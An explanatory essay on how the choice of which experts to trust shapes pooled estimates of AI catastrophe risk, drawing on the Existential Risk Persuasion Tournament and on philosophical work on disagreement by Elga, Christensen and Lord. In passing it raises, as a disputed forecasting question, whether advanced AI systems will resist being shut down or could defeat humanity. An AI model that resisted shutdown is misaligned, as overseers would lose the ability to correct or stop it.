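# Circularity in choosing which experts to trust on AI catastrophe

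## Why the choice of experts decides the estimate

Most forecasters use "AI catastrophe" to mean an event in which artificial intelligence kills a large part of humanity or drives it extinct. No such event has happened, so its probability can't be calculated from past frequency, and any estimate has to rely on the judgment of people who have thought about the matter. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, puts the probability near 0, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts it near 100%.

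Anyone who averages experts' estimates of the risk must decide whose estimates to count and how much weight to give each. People are usually given less weight because they have not studied the problem or because they belong to a group that already worries about it. How good those reasons are may depend on how large the risk is, which is what the average is meant to estimate. The danger is circular reasoning, in which a view about the risk shapes the choice of experts and their average then appears to confirm that view.

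A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability they assign to it. An *aggregator* is a person or body that combines several people's credences into one estimate, such as a government office that surveys specialists or a journalist who averages published figures. The *weight* of a person or group is the share of influence the aggregator gives them, and the weights add up to 1. *Skeptics* give AI catastrophe a low probability, and *concerned researchers* give it a high one. These names don't imply that either group is right.

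Most published figures fall between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's, but they vary widely. Rose Hadshar collected several in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that runs forecasting studies. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120. Fodor gave a 0.0005% chance of extinction from AI by the same year, which is 20,000 times lower. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but that difference seems unlikely to explain a factor of 20,000.

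### The linear pool

The simplest rule for combining credences is the *linear pool*, the weighted average. If n people hold credences p₁ to pₙ and the aggregator gives them weights w₁ to wₙ, the pooled estimate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1.

If we round LeCun's credence in catastrophe to 0 and Yampolskiy's to 1, a weighted average of the two equals the weight on Yampolskiy. An aggregator who gives Yampolskiy three quarters of the weight therefore reports a 75% chance of catastrophe, which reflects only how the aggregator divided the trust. Other rules don't avoid this problem, because a weighted geometric mean also needs weights and a median depends on how many people from each camp the aggregator asked.

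In many fields, an aggregator can weight experts by their track records. Weather forecasters make predictions every day, and a year of them is enough to tell the good forecasters from the poor ones. Whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 is an *unresolvable question*, meaning that its answer will not arrive in time to score the people who forecast it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists this first among ten challenges in running forecasting contests on such risks. Questions about the near future resolve quickly but may have little bearing on the long-run danger, while the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, by which time it may be too late to act.

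### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The same researchers were by then preparing the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a large attempt to get comparable figures from people of different backgrounds, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, gave its history in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). Ord had recently published a table of his own risk estimates in a book, and people cited them widely although they were one man's opinion. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock could find no systematic survey to compare them with.

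FRI recruited *domain experts*, chosen for their knowledge of a subject, and *superforecasters*, chosen for their record of accurate short-range forecasts. Tetlock had identified the superforecasters in earlier contests, with questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. Bridget Williams, in another post written with FRI, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Hadshar's summary swaps the two numbers).

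FRI recruited experts by writing to organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two independent analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The 80 selected were 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI risk as a priority.

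Neither group was a random sample of its population, and recruitment may have missed some of the most skeptical superforecasters and some of the most worried experts. Karger told Rodriguez that three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks and that forecasting them would be no fun. He said the most worried experts may also have stayed away because they preferred to spend fifty hours reducing the dangers.

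The tournament had four stages. In the first, each participant forecast alone. FRI then formed separate teams of superforecasters and experts, mixing experts from all the fields, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage it merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Everyone forecast the extinction and catastrophe questions for 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events. Participants also explained their reasoning, and teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, with cash prizes for the winners. Since FRI could not pay for accuracy about 2100, it rewarded forecasts beyond 2030 by how well each participant predicted the others' forecasts.

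The definitions were strict. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar gives these medians for AI as the cause:

| Forecast | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
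| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The expert figures here cover only AI experts. They are easy to confuse with another set from the same tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives 20% against 9% for catastrophe by 2100 and 6% against 1% for extinction, but those medians cover experts from every field and harm from any cause. At one point in the interview, Karger himself quotes 6% and 1% as the figures for AI extinction.

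The two groups gave almost identical medians, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, where both could draw on the historical record. They disagreed about AI even when they assumed that powerful systems would exist. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can fully substitute for human labor, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

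Four months of argument did not close the gap either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI, and that neither side changed the other's view much. Anyone aggregating the forecasts therefore still had two different estimates after the discussion.

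The passage of time will be of limited help in showing which forecasters were right. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The next batch is due in 2030, and the catastrophe question for 2100 will stay open until then unless a catastrophe happens first. Reaching 2100 without one would be only weak evidence about who was right. A forecaster who put the risk at 12% gave that outcome a probability of 88%, and one who put it at 2.13% gave it 97.87%. The second probability is only 1.11 times the first, so an observer who started at even odds between the two forecasters would end at about 53 to 47 in favor of the one with the lower estimate. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the tournament on his blog Astral Codex Ten, made the same point about extinction, writing that the participants were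 clever enough to see that survival would not distinguish a 3% forecast from a 0.4% one.

### What the weights do to the estimate

With two groups, the linear pool has a single free choice, the weight w on the AI experts. For catastrophe by 2100 the estimate in percent is

p = 12w + 2.13(1 − w) = 2.13 + 9.87w.

A weight of 0.9 on the experts gives an 11.0% chance of AI catastrophe. Equal weights give 7.1%, and a weight of 0.1 gives 3.1%. For extinction, moving the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the estimate more than fourfold, from about 0.6% to 2.7%, though nobody in either group has changed their forecast.

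A single forecaster has much less influence on the estimate than the weight given to the experts as a group. Suppose an aggregator pools individuals instead of group medians, gives the experts a total weight of 0.5 and divides it equally among the 30 of them, so that each has a weight of one sixtieth. If one expert's probability of catastrophe went from 0 to 1, the pooled estimate would rise by 1.7 percentage points. Moving the group's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 raises it by 7.9 points. Months spent improving the individual forecasts could therefore change the estimate less than the choice of whom to trust.

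Weighting each group's median by the group's size is still a choice about whom to trust, because the sizes depend on whom FRI recruited and who answered. With 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters, the AI experts get a weight of 30/118, or 0.25, and the estimate is 4.6%. If there had been 88 AI experts and 30 superforecasters with the same medians, the estimate would have been 9.5%.

How much this matters depends on what the estimate is used for. Karger's example in the interview is a policymaker who wants to bring the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5%. By the formula above, the risk is already below 5% if the experts' weight is less than about 0.29, so the policymaker needs to reduce it only if the weight is higher. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, had seen this problem in the work of Matt Clancy, who studies whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the dangers of the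 technologies it produces. His results changed a good deal depending on whether he used the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'. Karger advised running such analyses on both sets of forecasts and being uncertain about the conclusion if it changes between them.

Karger also resisted the idea that the truth must lie between the two groups' estimates. A linear pool is a weighted average, so it can never fall outside the range of its inputs. If both groups are too high, or both too low, no choice of weights will correct the error. He thought this was a real possibility, since there is very little research on how well people forecast events of very low probability.

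### The first explanations of the gap

People who commented on the results soon turned from the two estimates to the possible failings of the forecasters who made them. Karger noted that the superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk was at the low end of earlier estimates, and suggested that they may not know enough about the subject, or that the experts may be biased toward overestimating the risks. He could also argue for trusting either group. The superforecasters have a record of accuracy, at least over short periods and in fairly ordinary times, while the experts may be the only ones able to follow a field that is changing very fast.

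Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above both groups' estimates, so the tournament's results were awkward for him. He considered what might be wrong with them. He dismissed bad incentives, and also stupidity, because the two groups gave sensible and similar answers wherever past data existed. He took more seriously the possibility that participants did not know the subject well enough. Many of them, he wrote, had hardly met the arguments about AI extinction before, and a couple of months of discussion alongside dozens of other questions was too little time to absorb them. The same might be true of some of the AI experts, if they worked on something like robot arms.

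Alexander relied mainly on the account of Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters in the tournament. McCluskey recalled that many of his fellow superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he dealt with, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as they did. Alexander concluded that the disagreement was real and strong, and lowered his own estimate to between 20% and 25%, still well above either group's.

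A commenter on FRI's announcement argued that the experts who joined the months-long forecasting contest and stayed may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including extinction from AI, because joining is an odd thing for a busy specialist to do. According to the commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Rodriguez told Karger that before seeing the estimates, she would have been excited to hear from the superforecasters because they are trained to think in probabilities. When she read that their estimates were lower than the experts', and lower than her own on at least some of the risks, she found herself wanting to put more weight on the experts. "So I'm suspicious of myself there," she said.

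## The circular argument, premise by premise

Rodriguez had a reason to trust the superforecasters, and it stopped persuading her once she saw their estimates. She may have been right to change her mind, but she would have to defend the change without appealing to her own view of the risk. One can write the difficulty as an argument:

1. An aggregator should weight people by how reliable they are on the question at hand, which here is the probability of an AI catastrophe.
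2. Nobody can check that reliability against outcomes, because the question is unresolvable.
3. The aggregator therefore has to judge reliability from other features, such as a person's training, affiliations, record on other questions or opinions about how AI works.
4. Which of these features are signs of reliability depends on one's view of AI risk.
5. So the weights carry the aggregator's view of AI risk into the pooled estimate.

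To illustrate premise 4, suppose one aggregator thinks the danger lies in how machine-learning systems acquire goals. That person will probably regard years of work on the problem as a forecaster's best qualification. Another aggregator, who thinks fears of AI catastrophe resemble earlier false alarms about technology, will care more about whether a forecaster knows how often such fears have come true. Both could read the same 169 CVs from the tournament and rank them in nearly opposite orders without either making an error in reasoning.

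In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2007) divides the problem of using other people's opinions into deciding how far to trust an adviser's judgment and then adjusting your own opinion given that degree of trust. The linear pool is a rule for the adjustment. The circular argument is about how far to trust someone, a question Elga doesn't answer because it is so large and differs so much between weather forecasters, dentists and mathematics professors.

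People who propose a neutral criterion usually dispute one of the premises. An aggregator who gives everyone equal weight denies premise 1, that weights should follow reliability, but must still decide whom to include. Those who weight people by their record on questions that resolve dispute premise 2. They hold that accuracy on near-term questions carries over to the catastrophe question, so outcomes can serve as a check. Other methods score forecasters before the outcome is known, for instance by how well they predict one another's forecasts, as FRI did for forecasts beyond 2030. If such scores track accuracy, premise 3 fails, because the aggregator can judge the forecasts without considering the forecasters' training and affiliations.

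People who call skeptics uninformed or concerned researchers biased must reject premise 4, because they assume that ignorance or bias counts against a forecaster however large the risk is. Another option is to accept the whole argument, give up on a single estimate, and report one for each camp.

Premise 4 is too strong. Elga imagines a weather forecaster who has plenty of data but is very drunk. Everyone would trust her less, whether they expected rain or sun. Some features are therefore neutral, and the argument applies only to the part of the weighting that comes from disputed features. That part seems to be large in the tournament, because nearly all participants would pass the undisputed tests.

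Premise 5 also doesn't imply that the pooled estimate is wrong. If the aggregator's view of the risk is correct, the weights based on it may be good. But the aggregator can't cite the pooled estimate as further evidence for that view.

### Three reasons for discounting a forecaster

The simplest way to reason in a circle is to discount people because of their answer. An aggregator who ignores a superforecaster for giving far too low a probability of human extinction from AI is using their own estimate of the risk to decide whose estimates count. If the aggregator drops everyone whose probability is below 5%, then no weighted average of the remaining probabilities can be below 5%.

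Discounting people for their answers to allied questions is harder to judge. An *allied question* is one whose answer bears on the disputed one, such as whether advanced AI systems will resist being shut down. Suppose a skeptic is sure they won't, and the aggregator thinks the evidence already shows they will. Giving the skeptic less weight is not necessarily circular, because there may be separate evidence about shutdown. Elga defends the practice with the example of two friends who disagree about abortion and about most of the moral questions linked to it.

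Robert Simpson (2013), in *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, calls this a selective and self-serving dogmatism. On Elga's view, a small disagreement with someone who thinks much as you do should change your view, while a deep one with someone who thinks differently may leave it unchanged. Simpson thinks this is backwards. Beliefs about related matters go together, so if you judge the other person by their answers to related questions, you will find the original disagreement repeated in each of them and mark your opponent down every time. He argues that when you can't compare yourselves without begging the question, you should withhold judgment about which of you is better placed. If people should also move toward each other whenever neither has an identifiable advantage, then you must move toward the middle.

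His objection is weaker when the evidence on the related question would persuade people in both camps. If an experiment settled what AI systems do when someone tries to switch them off, and a forecaster kept denying the result, an aggregator from either camp could give that forecaster less weight. The problem arises when people split on the related question the same way they split on catastrophe.

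An aggregator may also discount people for a trait that merely correlates with their answer. In the tournament, far more experts than superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, so a rule that gave less weight to those attendees would probably lower the pooled estimate. That alone doesn't make the rule circular. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* describes a pilot over Alaska who concludes from the gauges that there is enough fuel to reach Sitka, then notices that the plane is above 13,000 feet, where lack of oxygen is likely to affect reasoning. If pilots at that height tended to be too optimistic about fuel, discounting them would lower the average fuel estimate. The discount would still be reasonable, because thin air impairs reasoning however much fuel there is.

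The reason for the meetup rule is more doubtful. One aggregator may say that people who attend have absorbed a group's opinions, and another that they have taken the trouble to think about an unusual danger. Which description is better may depend partly on how good the arguments for the danger are. A useful test is whether the aggregator would have adopted the rule before learning which way it moved the estimate. Rodriguez distrusted her change of mind because it failed this test. Passing the test is not enough, though, since someone who already knew that people at such meetups worry about AI could adopt the rule in advance for that reason.

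### Elga's horse race

Elga's best-known argument shows what goes wrong when people judge reliability by agreement with themselves. Under its unusual definition of an *epistemic peer*, you count a friend as a peer about a claim if you think you would each be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. Other philosophers define peers by comparing their intelligence, honesty and familiarity with the evidence. On Elga's definition, a person can have all those qualities and still not be your peer on a subject where you expect them to be wrong.

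Suppose you and a friend watch a race between Horse A and Horse B, and beforehand you regard her as your peer at judging races. You become confident that A won, and she becomes equally confident that B did. If it were reasonable for you to be 70% sure that you were right, simply because the judgment was yours, you would have some evidence that you were the better judge. Over a hundred such disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times, even if nobody told you which horses had won. If the races were independent, you could be more than 99.99% sure that you had been right more often than she had.

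That is absurd, since you have learned only how each of you called the races. Elga concludes that you should have thought yourself 50% likely to be right each time. The reasoning would be just as bad if you really were the better judge, because comparing your calls with hers couldn't have shown that.

Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, which means becoming more confident that a source is reliable merely because it agrees with you. Elga compares it to checking your color vision by looking at a series of red walls. Each one looks red, so you conclude that it is red and that your eyes worked properly again.

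An aggregator in the concerned camp could do the same with the tournament's forecasts. The superforecasters gave a probability of AI catastrophe for each of three dates. If the aggregator marks all three as too low, the superforecasters seem to have made three errors. A skeptic could mark the AI experts' figures as too high and reach the opposite verdict, also without checking any forecast against an outcome.

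Discounting someone for an absurd answer can still be legitimate. In a case that Elga credits to David Christensen, you and a friend work out your shares of the bill for a modest dinner. Your answer is $28 and hers is $280. You should think that you are more likely to be right, even if you are both usually equally good at arithmetic.

Elga explains this with the rule that your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given it before thinking the matter through, taking account of whatever you have since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. If your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you would have said in advance that she makes 80% of the mistakes when you disagree on hot days, then when you disagree on a hot day you should be 80% sure that she is the one who is wrong. An answer that strikes you as insane is the same sort of circumstance.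 Before calculating that your share is $28, you would have said that if you disagreed and her answer seemed insane, the mistake was probably hers.

Elga also considers a version in which your friend finds your answer just as insane as you find hers. If you have had many such standoffs, and each of you has turned out to be wrong about half the time, you should think the two answers equally likely. The dispute over AI looks more like this version, since LeCun's camp and Yampolskiy's could each treat the other's forecasts as the $280 answer. But nobody has a tally of how earlier standoffs ended.

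An aggregator can discount some answers without taking a side. For example, a forecaster who gives extinction by 2050 a higher probability than extinction by 2100 contradicts himself, whatever the true risk.

### Christensen's Independence principle

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen turns the objection to self-serving dismissals into a general principle he calls Independence. When you are deciding whether and how to revise your belief about a disputed claim P in light of another person's belief about it, you should assess how much credit their belief deserves without relying on the reasoning behind your initial belief. Without such a rule, he points out, a non-expert could dismiss any number of experts by arguing that P is true, so they must all be wrong.

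The principle excludes disputed steps in your reasoning for P as well as the assumption that P is true. Suppose you calculate your share of a bill as $42.87 and round it up to $43, but your friend says $45. You may not dismiss her answer on the grounds that the share before rounding is $42.87, since that figure is a step in your own calculation. If she agreed with you about the $42.87, you could use it. Christensen tentatively suggests that you need to set aside only the steps you have good reason to think are in dispute. Similarly, a concerned researcher whose estimate depends on AI systems resisting shutdown may not treat a skeptic as less reliable for denying that claim.

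You can, however, appeal to facts about how you reasoned. In another of Christensen's cases, you work out your share of the bill on paper, check it, then redo it several ways on a reliable calculator, getting $43 every time. Your friend seems to have taken the same care but announces $45. You can stay confident in your answer. Two people that careful almost never get different answers, so something odd has happened to one of you. You can rule out that you are joking, drunk or only pretending to check, but you can't rule these out for her. You could have made this whole argument before seeing the bill.

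Someone who has spent ten years on AI risk could say something similar to a critic who has spent an afternoon on it. The time each of them spent is a fact about how they reasoned, so Independence doesn't exclude it. But the argument is much weaker here than in the restaurant case, because it works only when the method is so reliable that careful people nearly always agree, and careful people often disagree about AI catastrophe. Christensen warns that most controversial issues are nothing like his extreme cases.

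Errol Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues that the Independence principle is false. In his example, you have moved into a new place and still get mail for the previous tenant, Adams. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes that Adams still lives there. You know that only you and your roommate do, because you signed the lease and have seen the rooms. It is surely fine to cite those reasons when you tell Priscilla that she is wrong, but your own belief rests on them, so Independence would require you to set them aside.

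Lord says that a defender of Independence can find some other reason to discount Priscilla, such as the fact that you have more evidence than she does, so his complaint doesn't concern the verdict. But he finds that reason odd. He imagines a referee who lets you say that you have more evidence but blows a whistle when you start to list it. He argues that if you may mention that you have the evidence, you may also mention the evidence itself.

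Lord argues that limiting the rule to people who share your evidence doesn't save it. If a professor and a student read the same passage and disagree about its conclusion, the professor may surely discount the student's view by pointing to the sentences that decide the matter. Limiting the rule further, to people who have the same evidence and whom you consider equally good judges, avoids the clear counterexamples. But the rule then no longer explains what is wrong with a student who dismisses the professor by saying that the professor must be mistaken, which is the kind of case Christensen meant the original rule to explain. Lord thinks even this version fails. If your roommate Mark has seen everything you have seen and still insists that Adams lives with you, your evidence about the apartment is reason enough to discount him, without asking whether he is drunk.

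In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen restates the principle in a way that answers part of this objection. He now says you must set aside the direct support your evidence gives to P, but may still use that evidence to judge how reliable you are. If you know that your friend makes mistakes whenever a bill contains sevens, and today's bill has three of them, you can use the figures on the bill to discount her answer, but you can't use your own total to do so.

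Christensen tests the new version on a counterexample from Andrew Moon, whose *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) proposes a different revision. A reliable source tells Boris that Peggy is at the party, and that if she is, Quinn is unreliable about where Peggy is. Quinn then says that Peggy isn't there. It seems Boris can dismiss Quinn only by relying on the disputed claim that Peggy is at the party. Christensen replies that Boris needs only the general fact that when a source known to be reliable asserts something and warns that a stranger will be unreliable if it is true, the first source is usually right.

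The same kind of reply fits Priscilla, since people are usually right about who else lives at their address. Lord would still call it a detour. Ethan Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, notes another ambiguity, since "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one particular episode of thinking or a type of reasoning. If it meant only the episode, a concerned researcher could set aside last year's assessment, go through the same argument again today and use the new result against the skeptics. Christensen's restatement rules this out.

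The disagreements in Lord's cases could be settled by pointing to a piece of evidence, which is mostly not true of the dispute over AI. If you showed Priscilla the lease, the argument would be over, whereas the tournament's participants exchanged arguments for months and hardly changed their views. A participant can compare the other side to Mark, who ignores evidence in plain view, but the other side can make the same comparison. Lord's objection does help an aggregator when one party really lacks some evidence, and the charge that skeptics are uninformed depends on skeptics being in that position.

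Philosophers have mostly used Independence to defend conciliationism, the view that you should move substantially toward a peer who disagrees with you. According to Martin Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025), that view has had a largely negative reception, and Lord is among the critics who think it relies on false principles. Lord says he has refuted only one way of arguing for conciliationism. The circular argument doesn't need conciliationism. A concerned researcher may be right to stay at 30% after hearing the skeptics. The argument shows only that an average that discounts the skeptics because of their answer gives no further support to the 30%.

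Christensen also considers what to do when the two sides share hardly any beliefs they could use to judge who is more reliable. His example is a man in a foil hat who says that almost everyone else is deluded and disputes practically everything you believe. A rule that you must change your mind unless you have independent reason to think yourself more reliable would make you abandon most of your beliefs, because he disputes any evidence you could give of your reliability. Christensen prefers a rule that you should change your mind to the extent that you have independent reason to think the other person is as reliable as you are. The deeper the disagreement, the fewer such reasons you will usually have, and the less you need to change your mind.

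Superforecasters and AI experts can't dismiss each other as cranks. An AI expert can check the superforecasters' track records without taking a position on catastrophe, and a superforecaster can read the experts' publications.

### Counting the prior twice

In a small numerical example, it is possible to see exactly where weighting by agreement becomes circular. Suppose that the question has only two answers, that the risk is high or that it isn't. The concerned camp says it is high and the skeptics say it isn't. The aggregator has no idea which camp is better at such questions. Each is equally likely to be reliable, which means right 90% of the time, or to be a coin-flipper, right 50% of the time. Each camp's overall chance of being right is therefore

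0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Before hearing either camp, the aggregator assigns an 80% probability to the risk being high. If it is high, the concerned camp is right and the skeptics are wrong, and the probability of hearing these two verdicts is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it isn't high, the probability is 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.21. The verdicts are equally likely either way, so by Bayes' rule the aggregator should stay at 80%.

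They do change what the aggregator should think of the camps. Being right is better evidence of reliability than being wrong. A camp that turned out to be right would be reliable with probability 0.45/0.70, or 64%, and a camp that turned out to be wrong with probability 0.05/0.30, or 17%. The aggregator thinks it 80% likely that the concerned camp is the one that was right. Its chance of being reliable is therefore

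0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 17% ≈ 55%,

and the skeptics' chance is 0.8 × 17% + 0.2 × 64%, or about 26%.

If the aggregator uses these ratings to pool the same two verdicts again, the concerned camp now has about a 72% chance of being right and the skeptics about 60%. Together, the verdicts are now 1.67 times as likely if the risk is high as if it isn't. This raises the aggregator's odds that the risk is high from 4:1 to about 6.7:1, or 87%. The table gives the results for this aggregator and for one who starts at 20%. For the third pooling, each aggregator recalculates the ratings from the credence they have just reached.

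| | Starts at 80% | Starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| After hearing both camps | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the concerned camp is reliable | 55% | 26% |
| Chance that the skeptics are reliable | 26% | 55% |
| After pooling the same verdicts again | 87% | 13% |
| After a third pooling | 93% | 7% |

The first step is sound, because a good reason to think something is true is also some reason to trust the people who say it. The second step counts the prior twice. The 55% and 26% came from the 80%, so using them to raise the 80% treats the aggregator's own opinion as new evidence from the camps. Neither aggregator learned anything between the two calculations, yet they are now further apart than before they consulted anyone.

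The same mistake is harder to see in a linear pool. If the two aggregators turn their ratings into weights that add up to 1, the first gives the concerned camp a weight of 0.68 and the second gives it 0.32. If the AI experts are the concerned camp, applying those weights to the tournament's medians for AI catastrophe by 2100 gives estimates of 8.8% and 5.3%. Each aggregator could publish the result as what the experts think, although the two estimates differ only because the aggregators started with different opinions.

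This is consistent with Elga's claim that comparing calls in the horse race teaches you nothing about who is the better judge. The aggregator in the example had a reason for the 80% that came from neither camp, whereas your confidence that Horse A won is simply one of the two calls. An aggregator who belongs to one of the camps is in the same position as you at the racetrack, and should not take even the first step.

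An aggregator can legitimately use ratings from a sound first step on a new question. If the camps disagree about that question and the aggregator starts at 50%, it can now move to about 62% in favor of the concerned camp's view. This can justify discounting people for their answers to related questions, as long as their verdicts on the new question add new information. If a camp answers the shutdown question and the catastrophe question from the same underlying picture of AI, its second answer adds little to its first.

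Christensen uses almanacs to make a related point about independence. Suppose you have excellent reason to think your almanac is 98% accurate. You believe that 99% of other people's almanacs are as good, and that the other 1% are worthless, right only 1% of the time. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on one fact, your confidence in that fact should drop sharply, to about 60% if every entry is simply true or false. If it contradicts yours on all 17 facts you check at random, you should conclude that the stranger has a worthless almanac and trust your own again on all 17, because two good almanacs would almost never disagree so often and you already knew that yours wasn't worthless.

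A concerned researcher and a skeptic may disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive, whether it will resist control and whether it could defeat humanity, and each might hope to reason this way. But the answers to these questions tend to go together, unlike the 17 random facts. Each would also need a reason from outside the dispute for being sure that their own side isn't like the worthless almanac.

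The error is most likely to occur in the aggregator's starting opinion, because few people form a view of AI risk without reading one of the camps. Suppose an aggregator starts at 50% and reads only the concerned camp, which by the figures above should move them to 70%. Hearing the skeptics should then bring them back to 50%. But if they mistake the 70% for their own independent judgment and weigh both camps' verdicts against it, the verdicts cancel out and they stay at 70%. That is 20 percentage points too high, almost three times the error from pooling the verdicts twice.

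## The charge that skeptics are uninformed

Many concerned researchers think skeptics consider AI catastrophe unlikely because they have never studied how one might happen, and that their credences therefore deserve less weight. If skeptics lack evidence that others have, an aggregator could discount their credences without arguing in a circle.

The charge is that skeptics don't know or understand some of the evidence and arguments about AI catastrophe, and that this is why their estimates of the risk are low. A survey could test the first claim if people agreed on what an informed person should know. They don't agree, because several fields bear on AI catastrophe and people who know one of them often know little about the others.

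### Which field makes someone an expert

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought skeptics and concerned researchers together for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. Much of the disagreement was about how long AI systems will take to far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often such systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger.

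Nobody is an expert on all four subjects. People who train neural networks probably know most about the pace of progress, while the AI safety literature deals mainly with the goals AI systems might acquire. Biologists and nuclear specialists know more about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Economists and historians have studied how societies cope with new technologies. Superforecasters may know none of these subjects especially well, but they have practice in turning scattered evidence into probabilities.

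Someone who weights expert opinions by knowledge of machine learning will put LeCun near the top, while someone who weights them by knowledge of the safety literature will prefer Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy has argued that expertise in one branch of AI doesn't make someone an expert on AI safety, just as writing software doesn't make someone an expert on cybersecurity. This comparison works if AI safety is a body of knowledge about a real danger. A skeptic might instead compare AI safety to astrology, because astrologers know the most about astrology but we don't ask them whether it works. Which comparison is better depends partly on how large the danger is.

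Machine learning researchers are the experts most often chosen. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, for the AI Impacts project. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that will affect the outcome.

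In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put two other kinds of expert beside the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters, again for extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological-risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
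| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |

Defining expertise as knowledge of existential risk gives an estimate more than twelve times as high as defining it as forecasting skill. Specialists in nuclear and biological risk (third row) have no special training in AI, yet their median is much closer to the AI experts' than to the superforecasters'. Ignorance of AI alone therefore can't explain why the superforecasters' estimate is so low.

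Other researchers define expertise more broadly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned 272 people in three rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel included policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. The panel judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so these figures can't be used as estimates of the risk of extinction.

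AI researchers also accuse worried people of ignorance. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much of people's concern about future AI risks comes from misunderstanding AI research, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". The respondents may have had the general public in mind. Still, an aggregator who let this majority judge who is informed would probably discount many of the people raising the alarm.

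Even among people outside the profession, whether those who know more about AI are more worried depends on how knowledge is measured. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely than others to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But Grace and colleagues cite a poll of American voters in which those who had tried AI were less concerned about it in general than those who hadn't.

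### A vocabulary test for AI researchers

Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) provides the most direct evidence for the charge. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. About two thirds of the respondents worked in universities, 16% in industry and 9% in AI safety.

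Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was carrying out the survey. All nine averages that Field reports for this group match multiples of one seventh to two decimal places, which suggests that only seven people answered those questions.

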